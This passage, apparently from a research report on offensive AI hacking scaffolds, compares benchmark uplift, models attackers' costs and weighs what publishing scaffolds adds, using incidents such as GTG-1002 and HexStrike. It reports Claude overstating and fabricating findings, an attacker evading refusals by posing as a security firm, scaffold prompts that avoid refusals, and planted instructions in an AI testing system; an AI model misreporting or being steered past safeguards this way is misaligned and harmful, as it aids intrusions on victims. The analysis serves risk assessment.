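All 19 models ran in the same general-purpose scaffold. It included a network scanner, a program for identifying web software, and Metasploit, which contains a large library of ready-made exploits. The weakest model succeeded on 32 of the 300 servers (10.7%) and the strongest on 208 (69.3%). That difference is too large to be chance, but smaller differences between models are less certain than they would be with 300 unrelated tasks, because the test covered only 30 flaws, with ten servers for each. If a model usually succeeds on all ten servers with a given flaw or fails on all ten, the test is about as informative as one with 30 tasks.

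Luo and colleagues also examined the failures and concluded that weak tools and poor use of them, rather than limits in reasoning, mainly hold back the frontier models. If the tools are at fault, a better scaffold should still help the strongest models, contrary to what absorption predicts. But poor use of a good tool may be the model's own weakness, and because Luo and colleagues used only one scaffold, they couldn't test whether better tools would have fixed the failures.

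### The cases side by side

The table brings together the main comparisons. In the first nine rows the scaffold changed, and in the last three the model did.

| Case | What changed | What stayed fixed | Uplift | Main confound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naptime, buffer overflow | plain prompt to tools, reasoning and checks | GPT-4 Turbo, tasks, 20 attempts | 20% to 100% (+80 points) | a Naptime attempt could take 16 steps |
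| InterCode-CTF | basic loop to ReAct with full history | GPT-4o, 85 tasks, one attempt | 26 to 71 tasks (+53) | Palisade tuned the scaffold on the scored tasks |
| Princeton experiment | original to self-revised workflow | Qwen2.5-32B-Coder, 36 tasks, one attempt | about 20 to 23 tasks (+8) | the new workflow could use more tokens |
| 2024 zero-day study | single agent to planner with specialists | GPT-4, 14 flaws, five attempts | 3 to 6 flaws (+21) | the team had more documents, tools and runs |
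| Incalmo | shell to toolkit | Claude Sonnet 4, 40 networks, time, attempts | 3 to 37 networks (+85) | the same researchers built toolkit and networks |
| ARTEMIS, live network | Codex to ARTEMIS | GPT-5, network | score of 38.6 to 53.2 | 20 minutes against ten hours, one run each |
| ARTEMIS, Cybench | CyAgent to ARTEMIS | GPT-5, test | 45.9% to 48.6% (+3) | a difference of about one task |
| Five scaffolds on Cybench | CAI to Claude Code or Codex | alias2-mini, 33 tasks, time | 7 to 15 tasks (+24) | CAI had a lower limit on turns |
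| GAIA, harder level | ReAct to three roles | Opus 4.7, questions | +14 or +28 | different tools, API errors |
| Mythos Preview on ExploitBench | Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview | scaffold, 41 flaws, turns | 0 to 21 flaws (+51) | the test supplied the flaws |
| CyAgent on Cybench | o3-mini to Sonnet 4.5 | scaffold, test | 22.5% to 55% (+32.5) | leaderboard scores on 40 tasks |
| 19 models on 300 servers | weakest to strongest model | scaffold, servers | 10.7% to 69.3% (+59) | only 30 different flaws |

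We can't tell from these figures whether scaffolds or models matter more. Several rows compare the best and worst of a group, so the gap depends on what the group included. The rows also don't show uplift falling over time. Uplift was 80 points with GPT-4 Turbo in 2024 and 85 with Sonnet 4 in 2025, but the tasks were completely different. The largest gains came where the simple scaffold lacked something the model couldn't supply, such as a view of a program's memory (Naptime) or reliable attack commands (Incalmo).

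The Naptime results are the clearest evidence for complementarity. Naptime added 2 points to GPT-3.5 Turbo's score on the buffer-overflow tests and 80 points to GPT-4 Turbo's. Neither a floor nor a ceiling can explain this difference, because the two models had almost the same score with twenty plain replies (19% and 20%). The open models that gained nothing from Incalmo fit the same pattern, although they started from zero.

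The best evidence that newer models can do work the scaffold used to do is that Sonnet 4.5 wrote from memory an exploit that Incalmo's library had supplied to earlier models on the Equifax network. The scores alone would be weaker evidence, because those earlier models already scored close to the maximum there with Incalmo.

These cases suggest that as models improve, they first become able to use a given kind of help and later stop needing it. This pattern is closest to displacement, but no single experiment has followed it from start to finish on one set of hacking tasks.

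### Harder tasks and the missing experiment

Displacement is right only if scaffolds become useful again on tasks that current models fail, and there are many such tasks. Opus 4.6 succeeded in every Cybench attempt that Anthropic ran, but it never ran its own code through any of ExploitBench's 41 browser flaws. Anthropic reports that every model tested could at least trigger the flaws, but only models since Opus 4.6 made any progress beyond that. This leaves plenty of room for improvement, but whether a scaffold could provide it is unknown because the published comparison mostly varies the model.

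Scaffolding also has more room to help with finding flaws than with exploiting known ones. *Decoupling Reconnaissance and Exploitation* (2026) tested five open-source penetration-testing agents on 50 web flaws. The agents succeeded in up to 90% of cases when they were given accurate information about the flaw, but found about half of the flaws when they had to search. According to the study, the main cause was trouble interpreting unstructured output. A tool wrapper that returns cleaner output might therefore help, but a stronger model might also read messy output correctly without one.

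A scaffold can also hinder a model on long tasks. Lovelace and colleagues describe a run in which PentestGPT's maintainers set the newer system to attack Enigma, a longer practice target. The system's supervisor kept ordering more exploration and never ordered an attack. The maintainers concluded that their design split the work too finely. Some scaffolds may therefore reduce a model's performance on harder tasks, while others improve it greatly.

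No published hacking study appears to have tested several 2026 models, each in several scaffolds, at equal budgets. Deng and colleagues' comparison used GPT-4o and GPT-5, and dos Santos ran only three models without his scaffold. Tech Times reports that results on CAIBench, an earlier set of security tests, varied by up to 2.6 times depending on which model ran in which scaffold. This suggests that a scaffold's effect depends strongly on the model, but the ratio doesn't show whether stronger models gain more or less from scaffolding.

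Such a study would need at least two strong models of clearly different ability, a plain and an elaborate scaffold, tasks that neither model nearly always solves or nearly always fails, and many repeated runs. *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (2026) shows that the repeated runs are feasible. It ran each of four models 100 times against one target, but used the same scaffold throughout. With a second scaffold, it would have directly tested whether uplift depends on the model, at least for that target.

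## What it costs an attacker to build and run a scaffold

A scaffold may not be worth building even if it raises an attacker's success rate. The attacker has to build it once, adapt it to new models, and run it and check its results on every attempt.

Let *F* be the cost of building the scaffold, *n* the number of successes the attacker gets from it, *c* the cost of an attempt and *p* its chance of success. On average,

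cost per success = *F*/*n* + *c*/*p*.

If each attempt costs *c* and succeeds with probability *p*, an attacker needs 1/*p* attempts per success on average, so each success costs *c*/*p*, including the failed attempts. Adapting the scaffold adds to the fixed cost *F*, and checking results adds to *c*.

Suppose an attempt costs $50 and succeeds 25% of the time with a free, simple scaffold. Each success then costs $200 on average. A better scaffold costs $10,000 to build and raises the success rate to 50%, which cuts the running cost to $100 per success, so it pays for itself after 100 successes. An attacker who stops after 20 successes has paid an average of $600 for each, including the cost of building the scaffold, compared with $200 using the simple one.

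The table changes one assumption at a time. All the numbers are invented.

| Assumption | Running cost per success, simple scaffold | Running cost per success, better scaffold | Successes needed to recover $10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | $200 | $100 | 100 |
| Checking adds $10 to every attempt | $240 | $120 | 84 |
| An attempt in the better scaffold costs $100 | $200 | $200 | never |
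| A stronger model succeeds 50% and 75% of the time | $100 | $67 | 300 |

If a scaffold multiplies the cost of an attempt by more than it multiplies the success rate, it loses money however often the attacker uses it. In the last row, the scaffold triples the odds of success, as in the original example, but the stronger model fails less often without it, so the scaffold prevents fewer failed attempts. Similarly, if cheaper tokens halve the price of an attempt, the attacker needs twice as many successes to recover the cost of building the scaffold.

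Like other measures of cost per success, the formula applies better to an attacker who will accept any victim than to one who needs a particular target.

### Building

The best figure for skilled labour comes from METR, which spent two to three engineer-weeks tuning the scaffold for each of two models. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) identifies them as OpenAI's o1 and the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The paper values an expert's time at $143.61 an hour, based on a Google engineer's salary. At that rate, two to three 40-hour weeks cost about $11,500 to $17,200. This excludes the price of test runs, and an attacker might pay much less for labour.

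A model can also do much of the work. GCAI, one of the two scaffolds that Alias Robotics built itself, is a 1,344-line program with five basic tools, a record of its tasks and a way of compressing its history. According to *Towards Cybersecurity SuperIntelligence (CSI)*, another 1,200 lines or so handle the process of improving and testing it:

1. A language model rewrites the scaffold, concentrating on one of eight areas, such as the prompt, the tools or the detection of flags.
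2. The software compiles the new version and runs it on Cybench tasks.
3. It calculates a score, with a weight of 70% on the share of tasks solved and 15% each on bonuses for speed and for using few steps.
4. It keeps the new version only if the score beats the best so far.

The researchers don't report what this search cost. GCAI's final run on 33 tasks cost $1,279. At that price per test, trying one change in each of the eight areas would cost about $10,000, though tests on fewer or easier tasks would be cheaper. A short program can therefore be expensive to produce. The search can also keep a version that scored well only by chance. After the search, GCAI solved five fewer tasks than Codex, which anyone can install.

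Automatic tuning seems to have worked better on mathematics. In *MLExpert* (2026), a model trained for machine-learning engineering rewrote a scaffold around the small model GPT-4.1 nano, using 30 competition problems from 2025. Without further changes, the scaffold beat simple majority voting on problems from three other years, with fewer model calls. Further training produced a more accurate scaffold, but it made 8.40 calls per problem instead of 3.51. If each call costs the same, the more accurate scaffold is cheaper per correct answer only if it solves at least 2.4 times as many problems.

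Building an agent that finds flaws in real software or websites can take much longer. According to PentesterLab (2026), a security-training company, two researchers built an agent over five months, and it found 126 vulnerabilities. If both worked full-time at METR's hourly rate, their labour would have cost about $240,000, or $1,900 per vulnerability. These figures are probably too high, since the researchers may have worked part-time and the agent may go on finding flaws. ULTRA RED's *I Built an AI Hacker. It Failed Spectacularly* describes spending a couple of days on an agent that didn't work. These are anecdotes, but they suggest that a working loop is only a small part of the job.

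### General coding agents as ready-made scaffolds

An attacker no longer has to write the agent loop, because Claude Code and Codex already run commands, edit files, manage long histories and recover from errors. Their developers pay for the upkeep. For an attacker who uses either tool unchanged, *F* is little more than the time it takes to install the tool and write a prompt.

The 2024 version of PentestGPT used three model sessions, for reasoning, writing commands and reading output, and a person carried out the commands. The 2026 version drives Claude Code or Codex instead of supplying its own loop. According to Help Net Security's *PentestGPT*, it takes the coding agent through exploring the target, exploiting it and writing up the result without human help. A packaged version includes both coding agents, so the user mainly has to log in. The older design is still available as an optional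 mode that works with more models.

PentestGPT's developers also tested whether their three stages improved on a bare coding agent given the same instructions in a single prompt. The change log of PentestGPT's *Automated Penetration Testing Agentic Framework Powered by Large Language Models* reports results on ten medium and hard XBOW challenges.

| Model | Solved in three stages, of 10 | Solved by one bare agent, of 10 |
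|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 5 | 7 |
| Claude Sonnet | 6 | 4 |
| GPT-5.5 | 7 | 7 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 3 | 4 |
| Total | 21 of 40 | 22 of 40 |

On the two OpenAI models, the bare agent used 13.0 million tokens, or about 1.2 million per solved challenge, while the staged version used 21.8 million, or about 2.2 million per solved challenge. Ten challenges are too few to show which approach solves more, but the extra tokens brought no obvious benefit here. The result is more credible because the developers had no reason to make their own design look bad.

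METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) found something similar on METR's own tasks, which are mostly not hacking. Claude Opus 4.5 did about as well in Claude Code as in a very simple ReAct loop. GPT-5 probably did slightly worse in Codex than in Triframe, a METR scaffold that proposes several actions at each step and votes on them, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. Ready-made agents can therefore match a scaffold that specialists developed, and sometimes a very simple loop can too.

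This lowers *F* for everyone, but it also makes a custom scaffold harder to justify. In the invented example, suppose a free coding agent already succeeds 45% of the time at $50 an attempt, so each success costs $111. The $10,000 scaffold, with its 50% success rate, now saves only $11 per success and needs 900 successes to pay for itself.

Free security scaffolds also supply some of the specialised parts. Help Net Security's *BlacksmithAI* describes one with a coordinator, five specialist agents, preinstalled security programs and a choice of models. The scaffold's developer still planned to add interactive tools and a browser that can click buttons and fill in forms, so an attacker who needed those would have to build them or wait.

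Coding agents also reduce the work of building a new scaffold. PentestGPT's change log lists Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5 as co-authors, though it doesn't show how much time they saved. People still had to decide what to build and whether it worked.

### Adapting to a new model

Connecting a new model to a scaffold can be as simple as adding one entry to a list, as in PentestGPT's older mode. Finding out whether the scaffold suits the model takes more work. Kwa and colleagues used one basic scaffold, with at most minor changes, for most of their models, but gave o1 a different one because o1 struggled to use tools and respond to feedback. METR's preliminary results in 2026 suggest that Opus 4.5 does better with ReAct and GPT-5 with Triframe.

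Small incompatibilities also take time. Starace had to modify his testing software so that Gemini could use Google's search alongside other tools, and he lost hundreds of Claude runs to API errors. An attacker who switches between companies' models to get the best price would keep running into problems like these.

A new model can also make part of an old scaffold unnecessary, so the money spent on that part loses its value. Deng and colleagues argue that many hacking scaffolds were designed around the weaknesses of 2023 models. Modules that summarised the history made up for short context windows, separate agents for each role made up for trouble with long instructions, and retrieved manuals helped models that didn't know the security tools. Newer models need less of this help.

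Code written for a particular kind of target may stay useful for longer, but only on that kind of target. Cochise, which specialises in Windows company networks, took over two of GOAD's five machines with each of the three newer models that Deng and colleagues tried, while none of the other four scaffolds took over more than one. But Cochise took over only 4 of their 13 general practice machines with every model, while the others took over 7 or 8 with GPT-5.

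In the invented example, three adaptations at $2,000 each would raise *F* to $16,000 and the break-even point to 160 successes. If the scaffold became obsolete before then, the attacker would not recover the full $16,000.

### Running and checking

About $50 is a realistic price for one attempt at a difficult exploit. In *On the Coming Industrialisation of Exploit Generation with LLMs*, Heelan (2026) had GPT-5.2 write an exploit for a small JavaScript engine with several protections enabled. The successful run took just over three hours, used 50 million tokens and cost about $50. He puts the true cost closer to $150 because he was running four agents in parallel. Published prices often cover only the successful run (*c*), but an attacker also has to pay for the failed ones, which raises the expected cost to *c*/*p*. Easier tasks cost less. In the Princeton experiment, improving an agent cost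 under $36.

Running a scaffold often costs much less than skilled labour. In METR's tests, more than 80% of successful runs cost less than a tenth of what a human expert would have cost. An attacker replacing paid experts could therefore afford many failed attempts. But there is no saving if each run costs a tenth of the expert's price, whether or not it succeeds, and only one run in ten succeeds.

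Someone also has to check which attempts worked. Kwa and colleagues timed people checking a model's changes to software. Developers who knew the code took an average of 3.5 minutes per result, and outside contractors took 8. At $143.61 an hour, 3.5 minutes cost about $8, several times the $2.10 spending limit per attempt in Kassianik and colleagues' Cybench runs.

Checking an agent's results costs almost nothing when success is obvious, as in a break-in, but it can be the largest expense when the agent searches source code for flaws. In clearbluejar's test of AISLE's scanner, Gemma reported 30 findings, most of them false. Even at 8 minutes each, checking them would take four hours, and a suspected security flaw may well take longer to check than an ordinary code change. A scaffold that automatically rejects false reports can therefore save money even if it doesn't raise the success rate.

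### What line counts and benchmark bills leave out

A scaffold's line count is a poor measure of the work behind it. GCAI has 1,344 lines, while the other scaffolds in the Alias comparison have between 293,000 and 600,000, mostly for features a single attacker could do without. But GCAI's count leaves out the language model that revised it, the Cybench tasks that guided the revisions and the security programs it runs. Writing about AI security systems in general, PentesterLab lists tests, accounts, logs, clean-up and human review among the work that makes a model's output reliable.

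Benchmark costs also leave out work that a real attacker must do, because the researchers supply the target, guarantee that it has a flaw and restore it after each attempt. A real attacker has to choose victims, learn what software they use and find out which data is worth taking. The attacker also needs servers and accounts that can't be traced back to them. If they use a commercial coding agent, the model's developer can refuse requests, keep records and close accounts. Running an open model privately avoids this, but the attacker then has to pay for hardware and usually gets a weaker model.

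Each failed attempt uses tokens and gives defenders another chance to notice the attack. SC Media's *Why human speed defense has failed*, an opinion article, describes the 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. Most of the agents' roughly 17,000 actions failed, and the author stresses that a person couldn't keep up so many failed attempts for days. The company's own AI-assisted detection gave the first warning, and defenders then used other agents to reconstruct the attack in hours.

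If each failure costs the attacker an extra amount *L*, such as a lost server or account, the formula becomes

cost per success = *F*/*n* + *c*/*p* + *L*(1 − *p*)/*p*.

If *L* is $500 in the invented example, the simple scaffold's three failures per success add $1,500, while the better scaffold's one failure adds $500. The $10,000 scaffold then pays for itself after 10 successes instead of 100. Benchmark costs can therefore greatly understate the value of a scaffold that avoids mistakes, unless that scaffold is also noisier and so has a higher *L*.

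### Who saves most

Novices probably gain most from ready-made scaffolds, because they couldn't reasonably have built one themselves. Sperisen and colleagues gave novices and technical users the best chatbots of August 2025 and up to eight hours to solve CTF challenges. Both groups found the harder challenges very difficult. The researchers now conclude that people without security expertise can solve all of those challenges with current agents, and that they need to do little more than install Claude Code. Both the models and the way people used them changed, so we can't attribute the whole improvement to the scaffold. Solving a CTF challenge also doesn't teach a novice how to choose a victim, avoid detection or profit from a break-in.

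A custom scaffold saves the most money for a criminal group that attacks many victims. With 1,000 successes, the scaffold in the original example would save $90,000 after subtracting the cost of building it. A small group with a few dozen victims would usually do better with a free coding agent.

A state team may want only a handful of targets, so it can't spread the cost of building a scaffold over many of them, but a failure may waste months of preparation. For five successes, raising the success rate from 25% to 50% cuts the expected number of failures from 15 to 5. The scaffold then pays for itself if each failure costs the team more than about $950 beyond the cost of the attempt itself. State teams also tend to have engineers who can build and maintain a scaffold. Irregular describes a comparable case, the GTG-1002 hacking campaign, in which a skilled team connected a frontier model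 to purpose-built software and became more effective.

No 2026 study appears to have timed how long people with different skills take to build a working offensive agent. Schachner and Wachter (2026) followed one undergraduate without hacking experience who used CAI, a free scaffold, to attempt challenges from a national competition. Because their study had one participant and used an existing scaffold, it can't show how long it takes to build one or how much skill shortens the work. A useful study would give novices, programmers and professional penetration testers the same model, budget and unfamiliar targets. It would record how many hours each group needed to get its agent to succeed for the first time, and to get it working again after a change of model.

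## What publishing a scaffold adds to attackers' abilities

The counterfactual effect of publishing a scaffold is the difference between what happens after the release and what would have happened without it. Publishing a scaffold that doubles an agent's success rate may not double what attackers can do, because some of them would have built something similar and others already have a free alternative.

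Suppose a plain coding agent succeeds in 20% of attempts on some kind of target, a newly published scaffold succeeds in 40%, and a scaffold that a skilled attacker builds privately succeeds in 35%. The table also includes an attacker who already has an older published scaffold and one who wouldn't otherwise have attacked. All the numbers are invented.

| What the attacker would otherwise have done | Success without the release | Success with it | Points added |
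|---|---|---|---|
| Built a private scaffold | 35% | 40% | 5, plus the saved cost of building |
| Used a plain coding agent | 20% | 40% | 20 |
| Used an older published scaffold | 38% | 40% | 2 |
| Not attacked | no attempts | 40% | 40 |

The release adds 5 points for attackers who would have built their own scaffold and 20 points for those who would have used a plain agent. If *q* is the share who would have built their own, the average gain is 5*q* + 20(1 − *q*) points. That is 18.5 points if one attacker in ten would have built a scaffold and 6.5 if nine in ten would have. Two people who agree on every success rate can therefore still disagree about how much the release adds, because they assume different values of *q*.

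The success rate also doesn't account for the number of attempts. An attacker who makes 10 attempts at a 20% success rate succeeds twice on average. If the published scaffold doubles the rate to 40% and needs less supervision, so that the same attacker makes 50 attempts, the average rises tenfold to 20 successes.

### GTG-1002 and its private scaffold

In September 2025, Anthropic detected a Chinese state-sponsored group, which it calls GTG-1002, using Claude Code to break into organisations' networks. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) reports roughly 30 targets, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

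The group had built its own planner–executor scaffold. Claude split each attack into small jobs, such as scanning a network or testing a password, and gave them to sub-agents. The surrounding code tracked progress, moved the attack from one phase to the next and combined results from many sessions. It connected Claude to security programs through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for giving models access to tools. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a flaw, while a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the attack.

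The group mostly used ordinary open-source scanners, password crackers and exploitation frameworks, and focused its own development on connecting them. Even with the scaffold, Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes made them up, for example by claiming to have passwords that didn't work, so the operators had to check its results.

The hacking group GTG-1002 is confirmed to have used an elaborate scaffold, but that scaffold was private. A published one could have saved the group some work, though it probably wouldn't have made the attacks much more successful, since the group could clearly build what it needed. Even if the group hadn't built anything, it could have used plain Claude Code with the same free security programs. It's unclear from the public record how many of the intrusions would have succeeded that way.

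### Confirmed use of published scaffolds

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. It reports that two attackers, GTG-50020 and GTG-50029, used public agent frameworks for hacking, and gives PentAGI as an example.

GTG-50020, a Russian-speaking criminal actor, ran an open-source penetration-testing platform against a target's web applications, with agents that tested for several kinds of flaw and exploited what they found without supervision. But the actor's most notable break-in came instead from planting instructions in an AI company's automated testing system, which then exposed the access keys it held. The actor tried similar techniques on about thirty AI companies in four days.

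GTG-50029 is a single French-speaking hacktivist who tracked 42 political organisations and related targets and broke into at least 14 of them. The hacktivist also wrote a scanner for exposed AI access keys, developed a new attack on WordPress websites with Claude's help, and built a search engine for stolen personal data. Breaking into a third of the targets is a high success rate for someone working alone, but Anthropic doesn't say how many of the 14 break-ins depended on a public framework.

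Both attackers could build tools, so without the public frameworks they would probably have written more code themselves or relied on a coding agent. The release of these frameworks mainly saved them time. Their decision to use the frameworks suggests that this was useful even to capable attackers.

Anthropic says that frameworks such as PentAGI reproduce much of GTG-1002's scaffolding for anyone who downloads them. If so, people who could never have built that scaffold can now get something similar for free. Anthropic's cases can't show how much these people gain, because the company chose the most notable operations, which are unlikely to include an unskilled attacker who downloaded a framework and failed. The uplift discussed in the report is the difference between attacking with AI and attacking without it, which would be large even if no one had ever published a scaffold.

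### HexStrike AI, from forum posts to deployment

HexStrike AI shows how easily people can mistake interest in a scaffold for evidence of its effect. HexStrike is a free MCP server that lets models such as Claude and GPT run more than 150 security programs as simple functions. On 26 August 2025, the software company Citrix disclosed three flaws in NetScaler, its equipment for managing network traffic and remote access. Check Point's *Hexstrike-AI* reports that within 12 hours people on underground forums were discussing how to use HexStrike to find and exploit vulnerable machines. One person claimed success in a Russian post, and other posts offered lists of machines for sale.

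None of this confirms a break-in. Check Point, which sells security products, describes the machines on the lists as seemingly vulnerable, but Daily Security Review's *Hackers Turn to HexStrike-AI to Accelerate Exploitation of N-Day Flaws* calls them compromised. The often-repeated claim that HexStrike cuts exploitation from days to under ten minutes also comes from the attackers. Check Point says only that a task can be *initiated* in that time.

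Attackers were already exploiting the most serious of the three flaws when Citrix disclosed it, so somebody had a working exploit without HexStrike. Attackers could also have scanned for vulnerable machines by directly running the programs that HexStrike wraps. One of HexStrike's central functions runs whatever command the model gives it, as any coding agent with a shell can do. HexStrike may have made the work quicker for people who didn't know these programs, but the forum posts don't show by how much.

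Daily Security Review also reports that HexStrike had gained over 1,800 stars (bookmarks) and 400 forks (copies of the code) in about a month on GitHub, a site for sharing software. Anyone can star or fork code without running it.

Better evidence came later. Tom's Hardware's *Google reports that state hackers from China, Russia and Iran are using* quotes Google as saying that a China-based actor tried out HexStrike with Google's Gemini model. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reports that a suspected China-linked actor used HexStrike and Strix, another hacking scaffold, against a Japanese technology firm and an East Asian cybersecurity platform. The actor ran HexStrike with Graphiti, a memory system that recorded which parts of the target were open to attack, and used Strix to look for flaws and check them.

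This confirms that attackers used published scaffolds against real organisations, but Google Threat Intelligence Group doesn't say whether they got in. An actor able to combine three systems could probably have connected a model to ordinary scanners, as GTG-1002 had done. The release may therefore have saved the actor some weeks of work.

### Villager and the attacks on FortiGate devices

Villager, a scaffold from a Chinese group called Cyberspike, became known for its downloads. Straiker, an AI security company, counted about 10,000 in the two months after Villager's release in July 2025. That count includes downloads by automated copying services and security researchers, as well as repeat installations, so it doesn't measure how many people used Villager or how many attacks involved it. Straiker was concerned that criminals might widely adopt Villager, as they had Cobalt Strike, a commercial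 program for security testing, but this was a forecast.

CyberStrikeAI, another open-source scaffold, is more closely linked to real attacks. In February 2026, Amazon reported that a Russian-speaking criminal actor had broken into more than 600 of Fortinet's FortiGate firewalls in over 55 countries within about five weeks. Team Cymru, a company that analyses internet traffic, later found CyberStrikeAI running at a server address from that campaign.

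A scaffold on the attacker's server is much stronger evidence than a download count, but it doesn't show which of the 600 break-ins the scaffold carried out, if any. According to Amazon, the attacker got in through management pages that were open to the internet and had weak passwords, without exploiting any flaws in the devices. Attackers have had programs for trying passwords for decades, and the commercial AI services this attacker used could easily have written another. CyberStrikeAI could have helped more after a break-in, when an attacker has to move through the victim's network. But Amazon found that the attacker tended to give up on well-defended networks and look for easier ones, so whatever help the scaffold gave didn't make up for the attacker's limited skill.

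Anthropic names neither Villager nor CyberStrikeAI in its cyber cases up to August 2026. This is only weak evidence that attackers rarely used them, because Anthropic sees only misuse of its own models, and Villager's designers built it around DeepSeek models.

### The argument that a release adds little

People who think publishing a scaffold adds little to attackers' abilities usually argue that attackers have substitutes, that scaffolds are easy to build, and that most of the hacking ability comes from the model.

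Substitutes exist. *Скачал с GitHub, указал цель — и вот твой ИИ-агент уже взломал Пентагон* (Antipov, 2026) describes T3MP3ST, a free scaffold that turns Claude Code, Codex or another agent already on the user's computer into a vulnerability hunter. Its developer reports 90.1% on XBOW's 104 web challenges with one attempt at each, against about 85% for XBOW's own system. (No whole number of solved challenges out of 104 gives 90.1%, so some challenges may be missing.) On ten flaws disclosed in 2026, a single agent found the right file, line and type of flaw in eight, and the full set of tools did so in all ten, a difference that could easily be chance. T3MP3ST's coordination of several agents, the part an attacker would find hardest to write, is still experimental.

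With T3MP3ST, HexStrike, Strix and PentAGI all available, another similar release probably adds little. But that doesn't justify every release, because the existing tools were once new releases too, and small additions accumulate. Suppose five scaffolds appear one after another and each adds four points to attackers' success rate, raising it from 20% to 40% in total. Each developer can truthfully say that the new scaffold adds only four points to what attackers already have, even though the five releases together add 20.

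Whether the second claim holds depends on who is building the scaffold. A custom scaffold can cost thousands of dollars to develop, but an attacker can install a general coding agent for almost nothing. Anthropic describes a Chinese-speaking group, GTG-10007, in which at least two operators were undergraduates. The group ran a lead agent that directed many sub-agents, and it stored target lists and stolen passwords in memory that persisted between sessions. Building such a system no longer takes a large organisation. The students weren't novices, though. One had interned at a security company and was interviewing for a job in offensive security.

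Attackers can also rely on very simple automation. Google Threat Intelligence Group observed APT45, a North Korean group, sending thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse known flaws and test exploits for them. This doesn't require a team of agents, so publishing a multi-agent scaffold would change little for an attacker who needs only a short loop.

For current models, the third claim has fairly good support. PentestGPT's three stages solved no more challenges than a bare coding agent, and among models run in the same scaffold, only Mythos Preview could exploit many of the browser flaws. But publishing a scaffold can still help a lot with tasks that a model can't do alone. Incalmo raised Claude Sonnet 4's score from 3 networks to 37. If its library of exploits fitted the target, publishing it when Sonnet 4 was the best model available could have helped an attacker far more than publishing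 it today.

### The argument that a release adds much

The opposing view is that many attackers never build anything, that packaged tools save time, and that improvements accumulate as people share them.

No one has counted the attackers who would never build a scaffold. The nearest figures are from Anthropic's data, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya summarizes in *Anthropic's first year of AI threat intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model*. Of 832 accounts, 67.3% (about 560) used AI to write malware and 6.5% (about 54) used it to help them move through networks they had broken into. Moving through a network is the kind of long task on which scaffolds have helped most, so these figures suggest that few attackers had got far enough to benefit. They don't show whether the other accounts lacked a scaffold, lacked access to a network or had no interest in such attacks. Mishcon de Reya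 also points out that more sophisticated attackers may avoid Anthropic's models so that the company can't watch them.

Even if most attackers never build their own scaffold, they won't all gain the full 20 points in the invented example from a published one, because a scaffold doesn't supply every skill an attack requires. Anthropic's investigators found that even in highly automated operations, people kept control of choosing targets, reviewing results and making money from them.

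A published scaffold probably saves attackers the most time just after a new flaw is disclosed, when many machines are still unpatched. An attacker can download it and begin at once, but might not finish writing one before those machines are patched. This advantage applies mainly to the first flaw an attacker targets, because an attacker who has built a private scaffold can reuse it for the next one.

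Free code also matters more to attackers who don't pay for their models. GTG-50029 ran for a month on stolen access keys, and affiliates of the criminal group ShinyHunters switched their attacks to a victim's keys after stealing them. These attackers pay almost nothing for models, so building and maintaining a scaffold makes up more of their costs, and publishing one removes much of that expense.

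Some evidence suggests that improvements accumulate. The actor that Google observed connected HexStrike to a separate memory system and ran Strix alongside it, and Anthropic reports that several operations used public frameworks or derivatives of them. Attackers share knowledge as well as code. Google Threat Intelligence Group reports that some tried a published add-on for Claude Code containing a condensed version of more than 85,000 vulnerability cases that the Chinese platform WooYun collected between 2010 and 2016. Google argues that this helps a model find logic flaws it might otherwise miss, but reports no test of this. The only controlled test of written guidance among the earlier cases was small and found no clear benefit.

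Adding parts to a scaffold doesn't reliably improve it. D-CIPHER solved more tasks with Claude 3.5 Sonnet after its designers removed the auto-prompter. Meanwhile, AI developers keep improving the plain coding agents that attackers would otherwise use, so a published scaffold has to improve faster than those agents to add more to attackers' abilities over time.

### Why HPTSA stayed private and ARTEMIS didn't

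Zhu and colleagues, who built the HPTSA team of agents in 2024, withheld its code and prompts because malicious actors could use them. OpenAI, whose GPT-4 model the agents used, had also asked them to keep the agents confidential. The researchers write that withholding the material was consistent with their group's earlier studies and with good practice in disclosing vulnerabilities.

However, their paper describes the system's design, including what the planner, manager and six specialists do and which public software libraries and security programs the system uses. A skilled programmer could rebuild much of the system from this description, so withholding the code mostly affected people who would never have built it. In the invented example, a release adds the most for this group.

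The withheld material probably had some value to attackers, since the team of agents did much worse without the specialists' documents. But Zhu and colleagues collected those documents from the web, and an attacker could do the same. An attacker in 2024 would also have needed GPT-4, because the team of agents failed with open models.

Lin and colleagues gave four reasons for releasing ARTEMIS. They argued that the added risk is minimal because similar tools exist and are easy to make, which is the only one of the four about how much attackers gain. Their other reasons were that hacking agents can serve defenders as well as attackers, that regulators need evidence, and that other researchers should be able to reproduce the work.

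That claim is in tension with the study's main result. If ARTEMIS is much better than existing scaffolds with the same model, those scaffolds weren't close substitutes, and releasing ARTEMIS could have added a good deal to attackers' abilities. But if ARTEMIS led mostly because it ran longer, attackers could have restarted Codex instead, and the release added little. The study's results don't distinguish between these explanations, so they don't show that the added risk was minimal.

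ARTEMIS also avoided the refusals that had stopped Claude Code and MAPTA, although it used the same underlying models. Lin and colleagues attributed this to its scaffolding and prompts. For an attacker whose plain agent refuses every request, a scaffold that avoids refusals raises success from zero. This advantage may be temporary, because AI developers can read a published scaffold's prompts and train their models or filters to recognise them. A private scaffold's prompts may stay unknown for longer. Attackers can also get around refusals without programming, since GTG-1002 persuaded Claude to cooperate by pretending to work for a security company.

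### Evidence from older attack tools

Security researchers argued about publishing attack tools long before language models existed, and some measured the effects. In *Before We Knew It*, Bilge and Dumitraş (2012) used records from 11 million computers to study flaws that attackers had exploited before the public knew of them. After disclosure, attacks on these flaws increased by a factor of up to 100,000. This suggests that many attackers who can't find a flaw themselves will use one once it is public. It supports the view that people who can't build a scaffold matter when estimating what publishing one adds.

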